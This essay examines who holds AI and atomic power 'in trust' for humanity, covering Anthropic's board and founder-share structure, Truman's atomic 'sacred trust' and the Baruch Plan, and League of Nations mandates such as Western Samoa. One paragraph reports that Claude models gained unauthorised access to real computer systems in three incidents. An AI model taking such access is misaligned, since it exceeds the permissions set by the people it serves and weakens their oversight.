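According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trustees elect three of the board's seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes in those elections. Two founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of these three seats. The trustees nominate the seventh director, but they can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee,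 which the founders are expected to control. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with choosing four of the seven directors, which is right only if the committee consents to the fourth.

Nasdaq's rules normally require an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust has so much power over its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore legally allows Amodei, a founder, to help veto the trust's choice for the deciding seat.

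If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees would have no vote on the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies them any authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They could explain their worries to the three directors they elected, but those directors would use their own judgement.

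If all three of the trust's directors object to a release and the other three support the managers, the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the trust's three, the board can refuse the release, demand more testing or replace the chief executive. No group of outsiders has comparable power at OpenAI. If the seventh director sides with the managers, the release goes ahead. The trustees could then replace their three directors with tougher ones, but they would still be one vote short of a majority. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees may have to remove directors to get what they want, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

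The seventh seat could also be empty. One of the trust's seats fell vacant in May 2026, when the director Jay Kreps resigned, and the trustees had not filled it by early October. Before the listing, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break ties on the board. If that rule is still in force, the founders would win a three-three vote. Their committee could create such a tie by rejecting every nominee, so the trustees would have a strong reason to nominate someone the founders liked. The trustees also have some bargaining power, because the founders can't fill the seat without a nomination from them.

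Even four votes might not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As Stokel-Walker recounts, employees revolted, investors applied enormous pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the board members who had removed him then left. Anthropic's trustees would have more legal protection than those directors did, and investors would have less influence. But if the board fired Dario Amodei, employees could revolt in the same way, and their shares might also give them a formal way to act.

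The trustees have even less influence over decisions that go to a shareholder vote. The founders hold another single share, Class F, together through a company called the Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. This strongly insulates the company from investors, and Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of what it might prevent. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but he offered so much that their duty to shareholders required them to accept. Anthropic's directors could weigh the public's interests and turn down such an offer, and investors couldn't easily vote them out for it.

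### "Distinctly equipped" founders

In its filing, which KSL quoted, Anthropic justified the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is the third premise of the trustee argument, that the holder of power is able and willing to act for everyone else.

Some evidence supports it. The founders know the technology extremely well and have stayed together for more than five years. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model especially powerful for cybersecurity, when it could presumably have earned more by selling it widely. It also decided not to build image and video generators. I would expect a company that cared only about profit to limit access to a powerful model less often.

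 The second is weaker evidence of sacrifice, because the decision freed computing power for research, and research also helps Anthropic sell Claude.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A good steward would report such incidents and plan an independent review, as Anthropic did, but the incidents also show that expertise did not prevent a serious failure.

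The bigger problem is the word "distinctly". It makes the claim a comparison, so the founders' good record isn't enough to support it. Anthropic would need to show that they are better stewards than the realistic alternatives, such as a board on which the trustees really did choose four directors. Being good at building AI is also different from knowing what eight billion people want from it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. The founders' expertise does little to answer this, since they acquired much of it inside that bubble. (Whether competence could ever give someone a right to rule is a separate question.)

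The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported as expected before the listing, each stake would be worth about $21 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which is unusually generous and would still leave each with about $4 billion. Giving shares away need not reduce their influence, since Class F keeps its 50.1% regardless. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

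This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's original argument for the trust, that good intentions are not enough and directors need to answer to people without a financial interest. Anthropic could reply that the founders protect the mission from investors, while the trustees protect it from the founders. The first claim is convincing, but the second depends on the seventh director, whom the founders can block.

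The founders' special power can at least end. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, and the share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days. That fits the argument from competence, since the power is tied to the people who are supposed to be competent. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trustees to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and by then the trustees will probably be people whom nobody outside the trust and the company helped choose.

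## Governments as trustees: the atomic bomb in 1945 and AI today

The US government claimed to hold a decisive technology on humanity's behalf seventy years before OpenAI did. On 9 August 1945, the day an American plane dropped an atomic bomb on Nagasaki, President Harry Truman (1945) said in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference*, "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force." The trustees were to prevent the bomb's misuse and turn it towards "service to mankind". The United States had appointed itself to this role, as the words "constitute ourselves" imply. Although "mankind" presumably included the Japanese, Truman promised in the same broadcast to keep using the bomb on Japan until it surrendered.

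Truman's argument had much the same premises as an AI company's. He said the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world", so the United States, Britain and Canada would keep secret how to make it until they found a way to control it. He presented their possession of the bomb as something the world should be glad of, thanking God that it had come "to us, instead of to our enemies".

### The proof of good faith

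Truman repeated the claim on 27 October in a Navy Day speech in New York's Central Park. He called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust" and said that it threatened no nation. As evidence, he cited American conduct in two great wars, which the world had seen. He added that thoughtful people everywhere knew the United States would keep this trust because it loved peace. Time magazine printed the passage and reported that Truman also reviewed 47 warships that day while more than 1,200 navy planes flew overhead.

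The American war record was real evidence, and many people in 1945 would sensibly have preferred an American bomb to a German or Soviet one. But the record covered only the past, and a foreign government had nothing to inspect if it wanted to check how the United States would behave in future. Truman also left little room for honest doubt, since he claimed that thoughtful people already agreed with him. Time magazine expressed more doubt, and described American and Russian policy as "curiously alike" in some vital respects.

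Truman explained his plans more precisely than he explained why anyone should trust him. On 3 October Truman (1945) had told Congress that Americans could use atomic knowledge "for the future welfare of humanity", but that the first and most urgent step was a law to control it at home. He would also open talks with other countries, but these would not cover how to make the bomb. He warned that without an international agreement there might be a desperate arms race, because scientists elsewhere already knew the essential theory.

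In November Truman went further. He read reporters a joint declaration with the prime ministers of Britain and Canada (Truman, 1945, *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*). The three leaders accepted that no single nation could keep a monopoly, and said that responsibility for making atomic energy benefit mankind rested "upon the whole civilized world". That is a better principle than a sacred trust, because it makes everyone else a partner instead of a ward. But the three would still withhold detailed industrial knowledge until there were "effective enforceable safeguards" against its use for weapons.

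### Who would give up what, and when

A trustee should be able to explain how the trust will end, and the United States explained this unusually fully. In March 1946, five consultants to the State Department proposed an international Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The authority would own the world's dangerous atomic plants and its stocks of bomb material. Once the authority was fully working, no nation would legally own an atomic weapon. Historians call the document the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

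The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The plan therefore did not rely on anybody's love of peace. The consultants understood that other governments needed this protection, because until the plants were spread out, those governments could only rely on America's "own peaceful purposes" or try to protect themselves with secret atomic projects.

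The timetable favoured the United States. The Authority's first job would be to survey and control raw materials, which meant sending foreigners to look for uranium inside the Soviet Union. The United States would share its knowledge of how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the Authority, or even when the Authority began work. If the plan collapsed halfway, the consultants noted, the main plants would still be on American soil and the country would be "in a favorable position". They also expected the American monopoly to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever happened. So the United States was offering to give up an advantage it expected to lose anyway, somewhat early and on its own schedule.

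Bernard Baruch, a financier, took a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority and the gradual stages but insisted on swift punishment for any country that broke the rules. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which he thought left too little time for a long debate.

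The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate system of control was working and the punishments were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), this meant the Authority first had to be able to ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Even then, Baruch's offer was subject to America's "constitutional processes", so the Senate could have refused to ratify it.

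Baruch defended this caution by saying that a country about to give up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". The Soviet Union could likewise have asked for more than words when Truman called the American bomb a sacred trust.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first, in his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* based on atomic energy (Gromyko, 1946). A telegram from the American embassy in Moscow, signed by Smith (1946), quoted his demand for the "destruction of existing stores of atomic weapons", which at the time meant American ones. States would discuss how to enforce the ban only after it took effect, and they would keep the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans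 still had their bombs, and under Gromyko's the Americans would destroy their bombs and trust that Stalin was not building any.

Stalin had started a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his personal archive. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. That was a fair criticism of the plan's early stages, but the monopoly would have disappeared in the final stage. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council's system. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

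A more generous offer probably wouldn't have worked. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts a private conversation in which a Soviet diplomat told Baruch's aide that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The aide concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence of American bad faith. Still, American officials never considered changing the staged timetable, the part of the plan that would have made other countries rely on American goodwill for the longest time.

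### Secrets kept from allies

Britain is a better test of the trust than the Soviet Union, because Britain was a friend, had helped to build the bomb and held written promises from the United States. The Quebec Agreement of 1943, as Brown explains, barred either country from using the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent. In 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both governments decided to end it. In November 1945, the day after the joint declaration, Truman signed a memorandum with Britain and Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation".

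As the British soon complained, the cooperation was neither full nor effective. According to Gordon Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, when Britain wanted help with reactors that could make plutonium for bombs, Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant more when he signed. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, objected that the Americans were happy to cooperate over uranium supplies, where they gained, but much less willing where Britain would gain. Canada also read the phrase broadly. In April 1946 the Canadian diplomat Stone (1946) told Acheson that Canada had shown how its prime minister understood the phrase by giving the Americans full information about its atomic work.

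Some of the American reasons were respectable. Officials worried that Britain was dangerously exposed in a future war, and that a private deal would undermine the talks at the United Nations. But Congress then wrote the secrecy into law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The scientists who backed the bill had wanted openness, but late changes added severe penalties for passing on nuclear secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act's "paramount objective" was America's common defence and security. Subject to that, atomic energy should serve public welfare, living standards, private enterprise and, listed last, world peace.

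Arneson called the Act "the inhibiting factor" in sharing information with Britain. In January 1948 a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended whatever remained of Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. The new arrangement allowed exchanges of information in nine areas and gave the United States most of the available uranium.

### What the claim changed

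On 23 September 1949, Truman announced an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union (Truman, 1949), and the American monopoly was over after four years. He said the government had always expected other nations to develop the bomb, but according to Burr (2019), the test came one to four years sooner than American analysts had predicted. Congress loosened the rules on sharing in *Public Law 235* (1951), and in 1954 it kept a general ban with exceptions for approved cooperation (U.S. Congress, 1954).

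The United States deserves some credit for those four years. It did not use the bomb again after Japan surrendered, although no other country could have retaliated with one. Truman left almost the whole stockpile with the civilian commission because his administration feared that the military might use it too soon. In the Baruch Plan, the United States cautiously offered to give a decisive weapon to an international body, which few great powers have ever offered to do.

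It is hard to know how much of this the idea of a trust explains, since a president who cared only about Americans also had good reasons to avoid another war and an arms race. The clearest evidence comes from cases where the promise and the national interest conflicted. When sharing information would have helped Britain more than America, the United States mostly kept its secrets. It kept its bombs as a deterrent against Soviet troops in Europe rather than give them up early, and it built more. In July 1946, while delegates were still debating Baruch's proposals, it began testing bombs in the Marshall Islands. Many West Europeans may have been grateful for the deterrent, but a government with no duty to mankind could have made every one of these choices.

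No one outside the United States could have enforced the trust. The commission reported to Congress, and the president answered to American voters. Britain could only appeal by telegram. The only effective remedy for a government that did not believe in the sacred trust was to build its own bomb, which is how the American monopoly ended.

### Whom American and Chinese AI is for

The main American statements on AI in 2025 promised mankind much less than Truman had. In January of that year President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made it national policy to sustain "America's global AI dominance". The stated purposes were human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. "Human flourishing" could mean everyone's, but in *America's AI Action Plan* that July the White House promised the same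 three things "for the American people".

The plan does offer to export American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, partly so that they would not buy from its rivals. A country that joined might benefit enormously, but as a customer, on terms that Washington could change. Some foreigners wanted a say through an international body, but Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He repeated this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

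The American government did not claim to be a trustee here. It said that it wanted to win, that Americans should benefit first, and that friends could share in the results. People may dislike this policy, but they can't accuse the government of betraying a trust it never accepted.

Chinese officials sounded more like Truman in November 1945. In its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published in July 2025, China called AI a potential "international public good" that benefits humanity. It promised to help developing countries build their own AI, and favoured a central role for the United Nations. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the time, likely to be based in Shanghai. This promise to humanity is more welcoming to the Malawian schoolteacher than the American plan.

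Calling something a public good still falls short of a trustee claim, because it identifies who should benefit without accepting a duty to those people in how one uses one's own power. China did not offer foreigners any control over its most capable systems or any right to complain about them. In its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026, written for a domestic audience, the Communist Party instead stressed technological self-reliance and China's own modernisation. A government can sincerely want to pursue these goals and share AI's benefits, but the Party did not explain in them which would take priority if China would rather not share the system most useful to it.

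On paper, the two governments promised humanity less than OpenAI and Anthropic did, though they have armies, courts and the power to take over a company. If either government took control of AGI development from one of these companies, it would start with a weaker promise to humanity than the company had made.

### The case for a national AGI project

In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how such a project could reduce its risks, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the goal would probably be to reach AGI before America's adversaries and to prevent authoritarian states from using it to seize power. That is a national aim, although many people in other countries would share it.

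Supporters could reasonably argue that this project would hold AGI for others better than a company does. American voters choose their government, but they did not choose OpenAI's founders. A single project would not have to rush out a model to beat a domestic competitor, so it might be able to slow down more easily. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their models' weights from foreign spies without government help. Finally, if the safest outcome is for several countries to limit or share AGI, as Baruch proposed for atomic energy, a company can support that outcome, but only governments can sign a treaty to bring it about.

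The project could also have stronger internal checks than most companies. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and anonymous dissenters would get a representative to argue for them. She wants leaders to plan from the start how to use a decisive advantage without violence, while leaving adversaries their sovereignty and avoiding retaliation. She calls this "a very fine needle to thread" and says that if it proves impossible, the project should be willing to give up on its advantage and turn to diplomacy.

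These are sensible safeguards against an accident or a reckless director, but they do much less for people abroad. The reports would go to the board, officials in the executive branch and the project's own auditors, much as the atomic commission reported to Congress. A classified project would probably also tell the public less than OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

Suppose the project could release a system that would greatly strengthen the American economy, but with a small chance of causing a disaster that would mostly hurt South Asia. A president who delayed it for the sake of Bangladeshis would have to defend the decision to voters in Ohio, and a rival candidate could promise to reverse it. The president might delay it anyway, since Americans do sometimes accept costs to help foreigners, as they did when they paid for HIV treatment in Africa. But the people at risk could not vote in the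 election. The courts would not help them much either, because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution.

Elections make a government more accountable to its citizens than a company is, which is a large advantage for those citizens. But elections can make a government's promises to everyone else less reliable, because the next government may not feel bound by them. Attlee had a memorandum signed by a US president, and within nine months Congress had passed a law that stopped much of the cooperation the memorandum seemed to promise.

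Other governments would have to decide whether they believed the project was well intentioned. Like the Soviet Union in 1945, they could accept the American timetable or start their own programmes. A country that thought AGI would give the United States a permanent advantage might feel it had even less time to choose than Stalin did. This is one reason some researchers prefer multinational projects.

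### States as trustees of humanity

Some legal theorists hold that a state is a trustee for outsiders even without a promise like Truman's, because the duty comes with being a state.

Eyal Benvenisti gives three grounds for treating states as trustees for humanity. States exist so that people can govern themselves, and a state undermines that purpose when its decisions control the lives of foreigners who have no say in them. States are also parts of a worldwide system that divides up responsibility for human beings, all of whom matter equally. And each state has exclusive control of a share of the earth's resources, and needs to be able to justify that control to the people it excludes. All three grounds seem to apply to a country that leads in AGI, although the third applies less neatly because AI models, unlike rivers, are made by people. The chips, energy and minerals behind the models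 are closer to what Benvenisti had in mind.

In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent start from private fiduciary relationships. A fiduciary duty arises when one party holds discretionary power over the interests of another, who is vulnerable to that power and can't control its use. Ruth has such power over Leo's money whether or not he agreed to it, parents have it over a child, and a state has it over everyone subject to its authority. Criddle and Fox-Decent conclude that the state must treat those people as ends in themselves and never dominate them. They say this is why no state can have legal authority to enslave or torture people, whatever treaties it has signed. They also think that states together hold some powers on behalf of humanity.

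Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory seems, at first sight, more useful than Benvenisti's to anyone who wants to control AGI. Benvenisti expressly limits his theory to duties, whereas Criddle and Fox-Decent use the fiduciary relationship to explain what makes a state's authority legitimate. A government might therefore argue that it gains legitimate authority over foreigners by treating them as its beneficiaries.

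The argument reverses the order in their theory, where international law first gives a state authority over a particular territory and population, and the fiduciary duty then limits what the state may do with that authority. No rule of international law has given any state authority over what AGI does to the rest of the world. Under the law of military occupation, an army that occupies a foreign city must keep order and see that civilians have food, because it has power over them. Fulfilling these duties does not make it the lawful sovereign, and it is supposed to leave. Similarly, a state whose AGI gave it power over foreigners would owe them a great deal on either theory, but would still need some other justification for having that power.

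Even as a theory of duties, it may require less than it appears to. For an AGI project, Benvenisti's minimum duties would mean warning other countries about a dangerous flaw, sharing research on how to prevent accidents, and hearing from governments before a release that could disrupt their economies. These would improve on current practice. But the hard decisions, such as whether to delay a powerful system or give up a military lead, require large sacrifices, and Benvenisti leaves a state much more freedom to put its own citizens first in those cases.

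The legal scholar Seth Davis doubts the comparison between governments and private trustees. In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), he argued that private fiduciary law depends on identifiable beneficiaries and a reasonably clear idea of what loyalty to them requires. Governments serve many people whose interests conflict, so a judge enforcing a government's duty of loyalty would have to decide political questions. Davis was writing about a government's duties to its own people, and his objection is stronger when the beneficiaries are all of humanity. Defenders of the comparison can answer that some parts of the duty, such as consulting people or giving reasons, are clear enough to enforce. That seems right, but a state could meet both requirements without changing its plans.

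In *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire* (2015), the historian Andrew Fitzmaurice showed that early modern writers used the same ideas of human fellowship and care for others to justify both the state and its expansion overseas. He thinks that arguments for sovereign trusteeship are still ambiguous for this reason, and easy for a powerful state to manipulate. A government that wanted to control AGI could quote Benvenisti's theory and leave out that it is limited to duties.

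## Colonial trusteeship and the League of Nations mandates

European empires justified much of their rule by saying that they governed other peoples for those peoples' own good. After the First World War, the victors accepted more outside oversight of the territories they had taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire than Truman later accepted for the bomb. They let an international commission read their reports, question their officials and receive complaints from the people they ruled. These territories were called mandates, and one of them, now Namibia, became independent only in 1990, so the record of supervised trusteeship covers seventy years.

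### Burke, Leopold and Lugard

In December 1783 Edmund Burke spoke for a bill to take the government of British India away from the East India Company, a trading company that commanded an army of 60,000 and ruled about thirty million people. Burke accepted that the Company had genuine rights under the charter it had paid for. But he argued in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783* that anyone who holds political power over other people must ultimately use it for their benefit. Such power was "in the strictest sense a trust", so its holder had to account for it and would lose it by straying far enough from its purpose. Burke thought it should be taken away only if the abuse was great, habitual and incurable, and affected something important.

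Burke wanted the Company to answer to Parliament, which had granted its charter. But he said in the speech that Britain held its Indian possessions under a charter from the Mughal emperor, and that the Company had stopped paying the emperor the £260,000 a year it had promised him. If a trustee answers to whoever granted the power, the emperor had a claim too. Burke replied that only Parliament could provide a remedy. This was true in practice, but it left thirty million Indians relying on distant legislators. Burke complained that the bill's opponents had been silent about Indians' interests. The House of Lords rejected the bill later that month.

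A century later, King Leopold II of Belgium claimed the Congo on humanitarian grounds, with much less supervision than Burke had wanted for India. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, more than a dozen governments promised to care for the well-being of Africans in the Congo basin. Leopold controlled a private association, and around the same time most of these governments recognised it as the territory's government. At a second conference, in Brussels in 1889–90, they let him charge import duties to help pay for the fight against the slave trade. Neither conference created a body that could inspect his rule or hear complaints from the Congolese.

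King Leopold's agents in the Congo forced people to collect rubber by taking hostages, killing and mutilating. Historians disagree about how many people died, but many estimates are in the millions. Missionaries, a British consul and a journalist exposed the abuses, and Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. The case matters even to AI founders who are nothing like Leopold, because governments endorsed promises he had written himself, and for about twenty years their endorsement made it easier for him to do as he liked.

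The philosopher John Stuart Mill had defended ruling other peoples for their own good. Frederick Lugard, a former governor of Nigeria, added a second beneficiary in *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa* (1922). In his view, a colonial power was a trustee both for the advancement of its African subjects and for the rest of mankind, which needed the resources of the tropics. The two aims could be compatible, since trade can benefit both sides. But adding a second beneficiary weakened the colonial power's duty of loyalty to its subjects, and the colonial power was itself part of the mankind that wanted the resources.

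*New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa* (Hassall, 2016) quotes a passage from the League's 1922 minutes justifying the use of indentured labourers from China. According to the passage, abundant fruit made Pacific islanders disinclined to work, and "mankind cannot be indefinitely deprived" of what their islands could produce. The interests of humanity were thus a reason to override the islanders' wishes. A company that holds AGI for "all of humanity" could use the same reasoning against anyone who stood in its way.

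### Article 22

President Woodrow Wilson's talk of self-determination made it awkward for the Allies simply to annex what they had conquered. Their compromise was Article 22 of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty. In the text the United Nations reproduces as *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, the conquered territories contained peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. Their well-being and development formed "a sacred trust of civilization", and "advanced nations" would act as their guardians on the League's behalf. There were three classes of mandate:

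- **Class A** covered the former Ottoman lands, such as Iraq, Syria and Palestine. The Covenant provisionally recognised communities there as independent nations, which needed advice and assistance until they could stand alone.
- **Class B** covered most of Germany's African colonies. The mandatory, meaning the state in charge, governed them directly, but had to suppress the slave trade, build no military bases and give all League members equal access to trade.
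- **Class C** covered South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands. The mandatory could govern them under its own laws, as if they were part of its own territory.

The principal Allied powers divided the mandates among themselves, mostly giving each territory to whichever of them already occupied it, and the League's Council then confirmed the terms. Seven powers received fourteen territories. The Covenant made the wishes of the Class A communities "a principal consideration" in choosing their mandatory, but when a Syrian congress rejected French rule in 1920, France sent an army to Damascus. The Covenant made no such promise to the other two classes. A parliamentary paper of 1947, held by the National Library of New Zealand, acknowledged that nobody had formally consulted the residents of Western Samoa.

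The Covenant also gave no date for the end of any mandate, and only Class A mandates came with a clear expectation that the mandatory power would leave. In 1924 the League asked why Samoans could not sit on their territory's legislative council or vote for its members. Sir James Allen, representing New Zealand, answered that they would get a share in the council "when the New Zealand Government thought it wise".

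### Reports, questions and petitions

The Permanent Mandates Commission first met in October 1921. To make the commission independent, the League chose most of the members from countries that held no mandates. But of the nine countries represented at that first session, only Sweden had no colonies.

Each mandatory sent the Commission an annual report based on a long questionnaire, then sent a representative to answer questions in person. The Commission passed its conclusions to the League's Council. According to Hassall, the Commission's members took this work seriously. They asked New Zealand why it had lent Samoa £100,000 at 5% interest when mandatories were not supposed to profit. They also asked whether it was forced labour to make villagers maintain roads without pay or face a £2 fine. When a newspaper reported that New Zealand's prime minister had said of the questionnaire, "Who would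 answer such a silly thing as that?", the Commission's chairman demanded an explanation.

But the Commission sent no inspectors, so it depended heavily on what the mandatory power chose to tell it. The Commission could only advise the Council, which had no easy way to make a mandatory power obey.

The League Council introduced petitions in 1923, though the Covenant did not mention them. The International Court of Justice's *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) describes them as having made the supervision more effective. The Council required the inhabitants of a mandate to send petitions through the government that ruled them, which could attach its own comments. This gave the accused government a fair chance to reply, but it also let that government learn who had complained while it still had power over them.

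The historian Susan Pedersen's *The Guardians* studies all fourteen mandated territories and compares the League's records with those of the governments it supervised. In an interview, the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), she said that mandatory powers generally did not govern mandates better than colonies, or even differently. Conditions varied widely in both. The League did change the setting for arguments about empire. Governments had to defend their conduct before foreigners and the press, and this gradually affected what the world regarded as legitimate.

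That pressure sometimes worked. In Hong Kong, a colony rather than a mandate, Pedersen found that Britain moved towards legislation on child slavery partly to keep the League from interfering. Britain also found answering for Iraq in Geneva so burdensome that it preferred to declare the country fit for independence in 1932, while keeping a great deal of military and economic influence there. The pressure depended on publicity. Until 1934 the League's full Assembly debated the Commission's reports, but after Germany left the League, only the Council reviewed them, and Pedersen thinks the supervision was largely routine by the later 1930s.

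Hassall is more optimistic and argues that scrutiny moved New Zealand's officials in Samoa from an imperial attitude towards one of trusteeship. His evidence is mainly what those officials told the Commission between 1922 and 1927. It is good evidence that they learned to report more carefully but weaker evidence that they governed better, and many Samoans thought they governed badly.

### The Samoan petition

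New Zealand occupied Western Samoa in 1914. In 1918 its administrators mishandled an influenza epidemic that killed more than a fifth of the population, according to Te Ara's *Transporting Mau prisoners*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia. By 1927 a movement called the Mau was resisting New Zealand's rule peacefully. Its best-known supporter was Olaf Nelson, a wealthy trader of Samoan and European descent, and New Zealand deported him for five years.

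In 1928 the Mau's supporters petitioned the League. In his pamphlet *Samoa at Geneva* (held by NZETC, an online archive of New Zealand texts), Nelson counted 7,982 signatures from about 8,500 adult male taxpayers, or roughly 94%. Te Ara gives the share as 86%. Either figure is strong evidence of what Samoans wanted. The New Zealand Herald (1928) reported that the New Zealand government forwarded the petition to Geneva, as the rules required.

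Nelson travelled to Geneva with a power of attorney from the petitioners. The Commission would not hear him, because the Council had ruled that no petitioner could appear in person, and he could not watch the hearing either. New Zealand's representative attended and brought Sir George Richardson, the former administrator whom the petition accused. Lugard, by now the Commission's British member, tried to stop his colleagues from meeting Nelson privately, but they would not agree.

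The Commission found that the petitioners had not substantiated any important charge. In its report (reproduced in NZETC's *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*), it praised New Zealand's work on health and education. It could not "too strongly condemn" Nelson, whom it accused of working on "an impressionable people" for his own ends. It hoped the Samoans would realise he had misled them, and recommended a policy "both firm and liberal".

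The Commission had some grounds for its conclusion. Nelson traded in copra (dried coconut) and stood to gain from a change of government policy, and two New Zealand judges had taken evidence in Samoa for weeks before supporting the administration. But New Zealand had appointed those judges, and the Commission heard in person only from the accused government. It also needed to explain why almost every man in the country had signed. Pedersen attributes the Commission's conclusion to race. Samoa had representative institutions, a working economy and near-universal literacy, yet only the Spanish member, Leopoldo Palacios, saw that the Mau resembled the national movements of the Baltic or the Balkans.

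Nelson concluded that a mandate was worse than annexation. He argued in his pamphlet (NZETC text) that an annexed people at least became citizens of the country that took them over, while the Samoans could not vote in New Zealand or get a hearing at the League of Nations in Geneva.

In November 1929 the Mau appealed to the British king in what the National Library of New Zealand's *Petition to the King* describes as the fifth Samoan petition. On 28 December police tried to arrest a Mau official during a march in Apia, the capital. In the struggle that followed, police shot eight Samoans dead, including the high chief Tupua Tamasese Lealofi III, who was trying to calm the crowd, and marchers beat a constable to death. The coroner found the rifle fire understandable but unnecessary, according to NZHistory's *Black Saturday*. The administration then outlawed the Mau, and marines hunted its members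 through the bush. Nelson came home in 1933, and New Zealand deported him again the next year.

Relief finally came in 1935, when New Zealand's voters elected a Labour government that made peace with the Mau and let Nelson return. The Samoans had been right to want a say in New Zealand's politics, and they were lucky that those who could vote there changed the government. Western Samoa became independent in 1962, after a period under the United Nations trusteeship system, which replaced the mandates.

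### South West Africa

South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, as a Class C mandate in 1920. When the League dissolved in 1946, the United Nations expected the remaining mandatories to bring their territories into its new trusteeship system. South Africa instead asked to absorb the territory, saying it had consulted the inhabitants. The UN General Assembly refused, and South Africa agreed to leave the territory's status unchanged.

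South Africa then argued that its obligations under the South West Africa mandate had ended with the League. Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) traces this position to 1946. But that April, South Africa had told the League that it regarded the League's dissolution as "in no way diminishing its obligations". In 1947 it was still promising to send the UN reports. It stopped sending them in 1949, a year after the National Party came to power and began to build apartheid.

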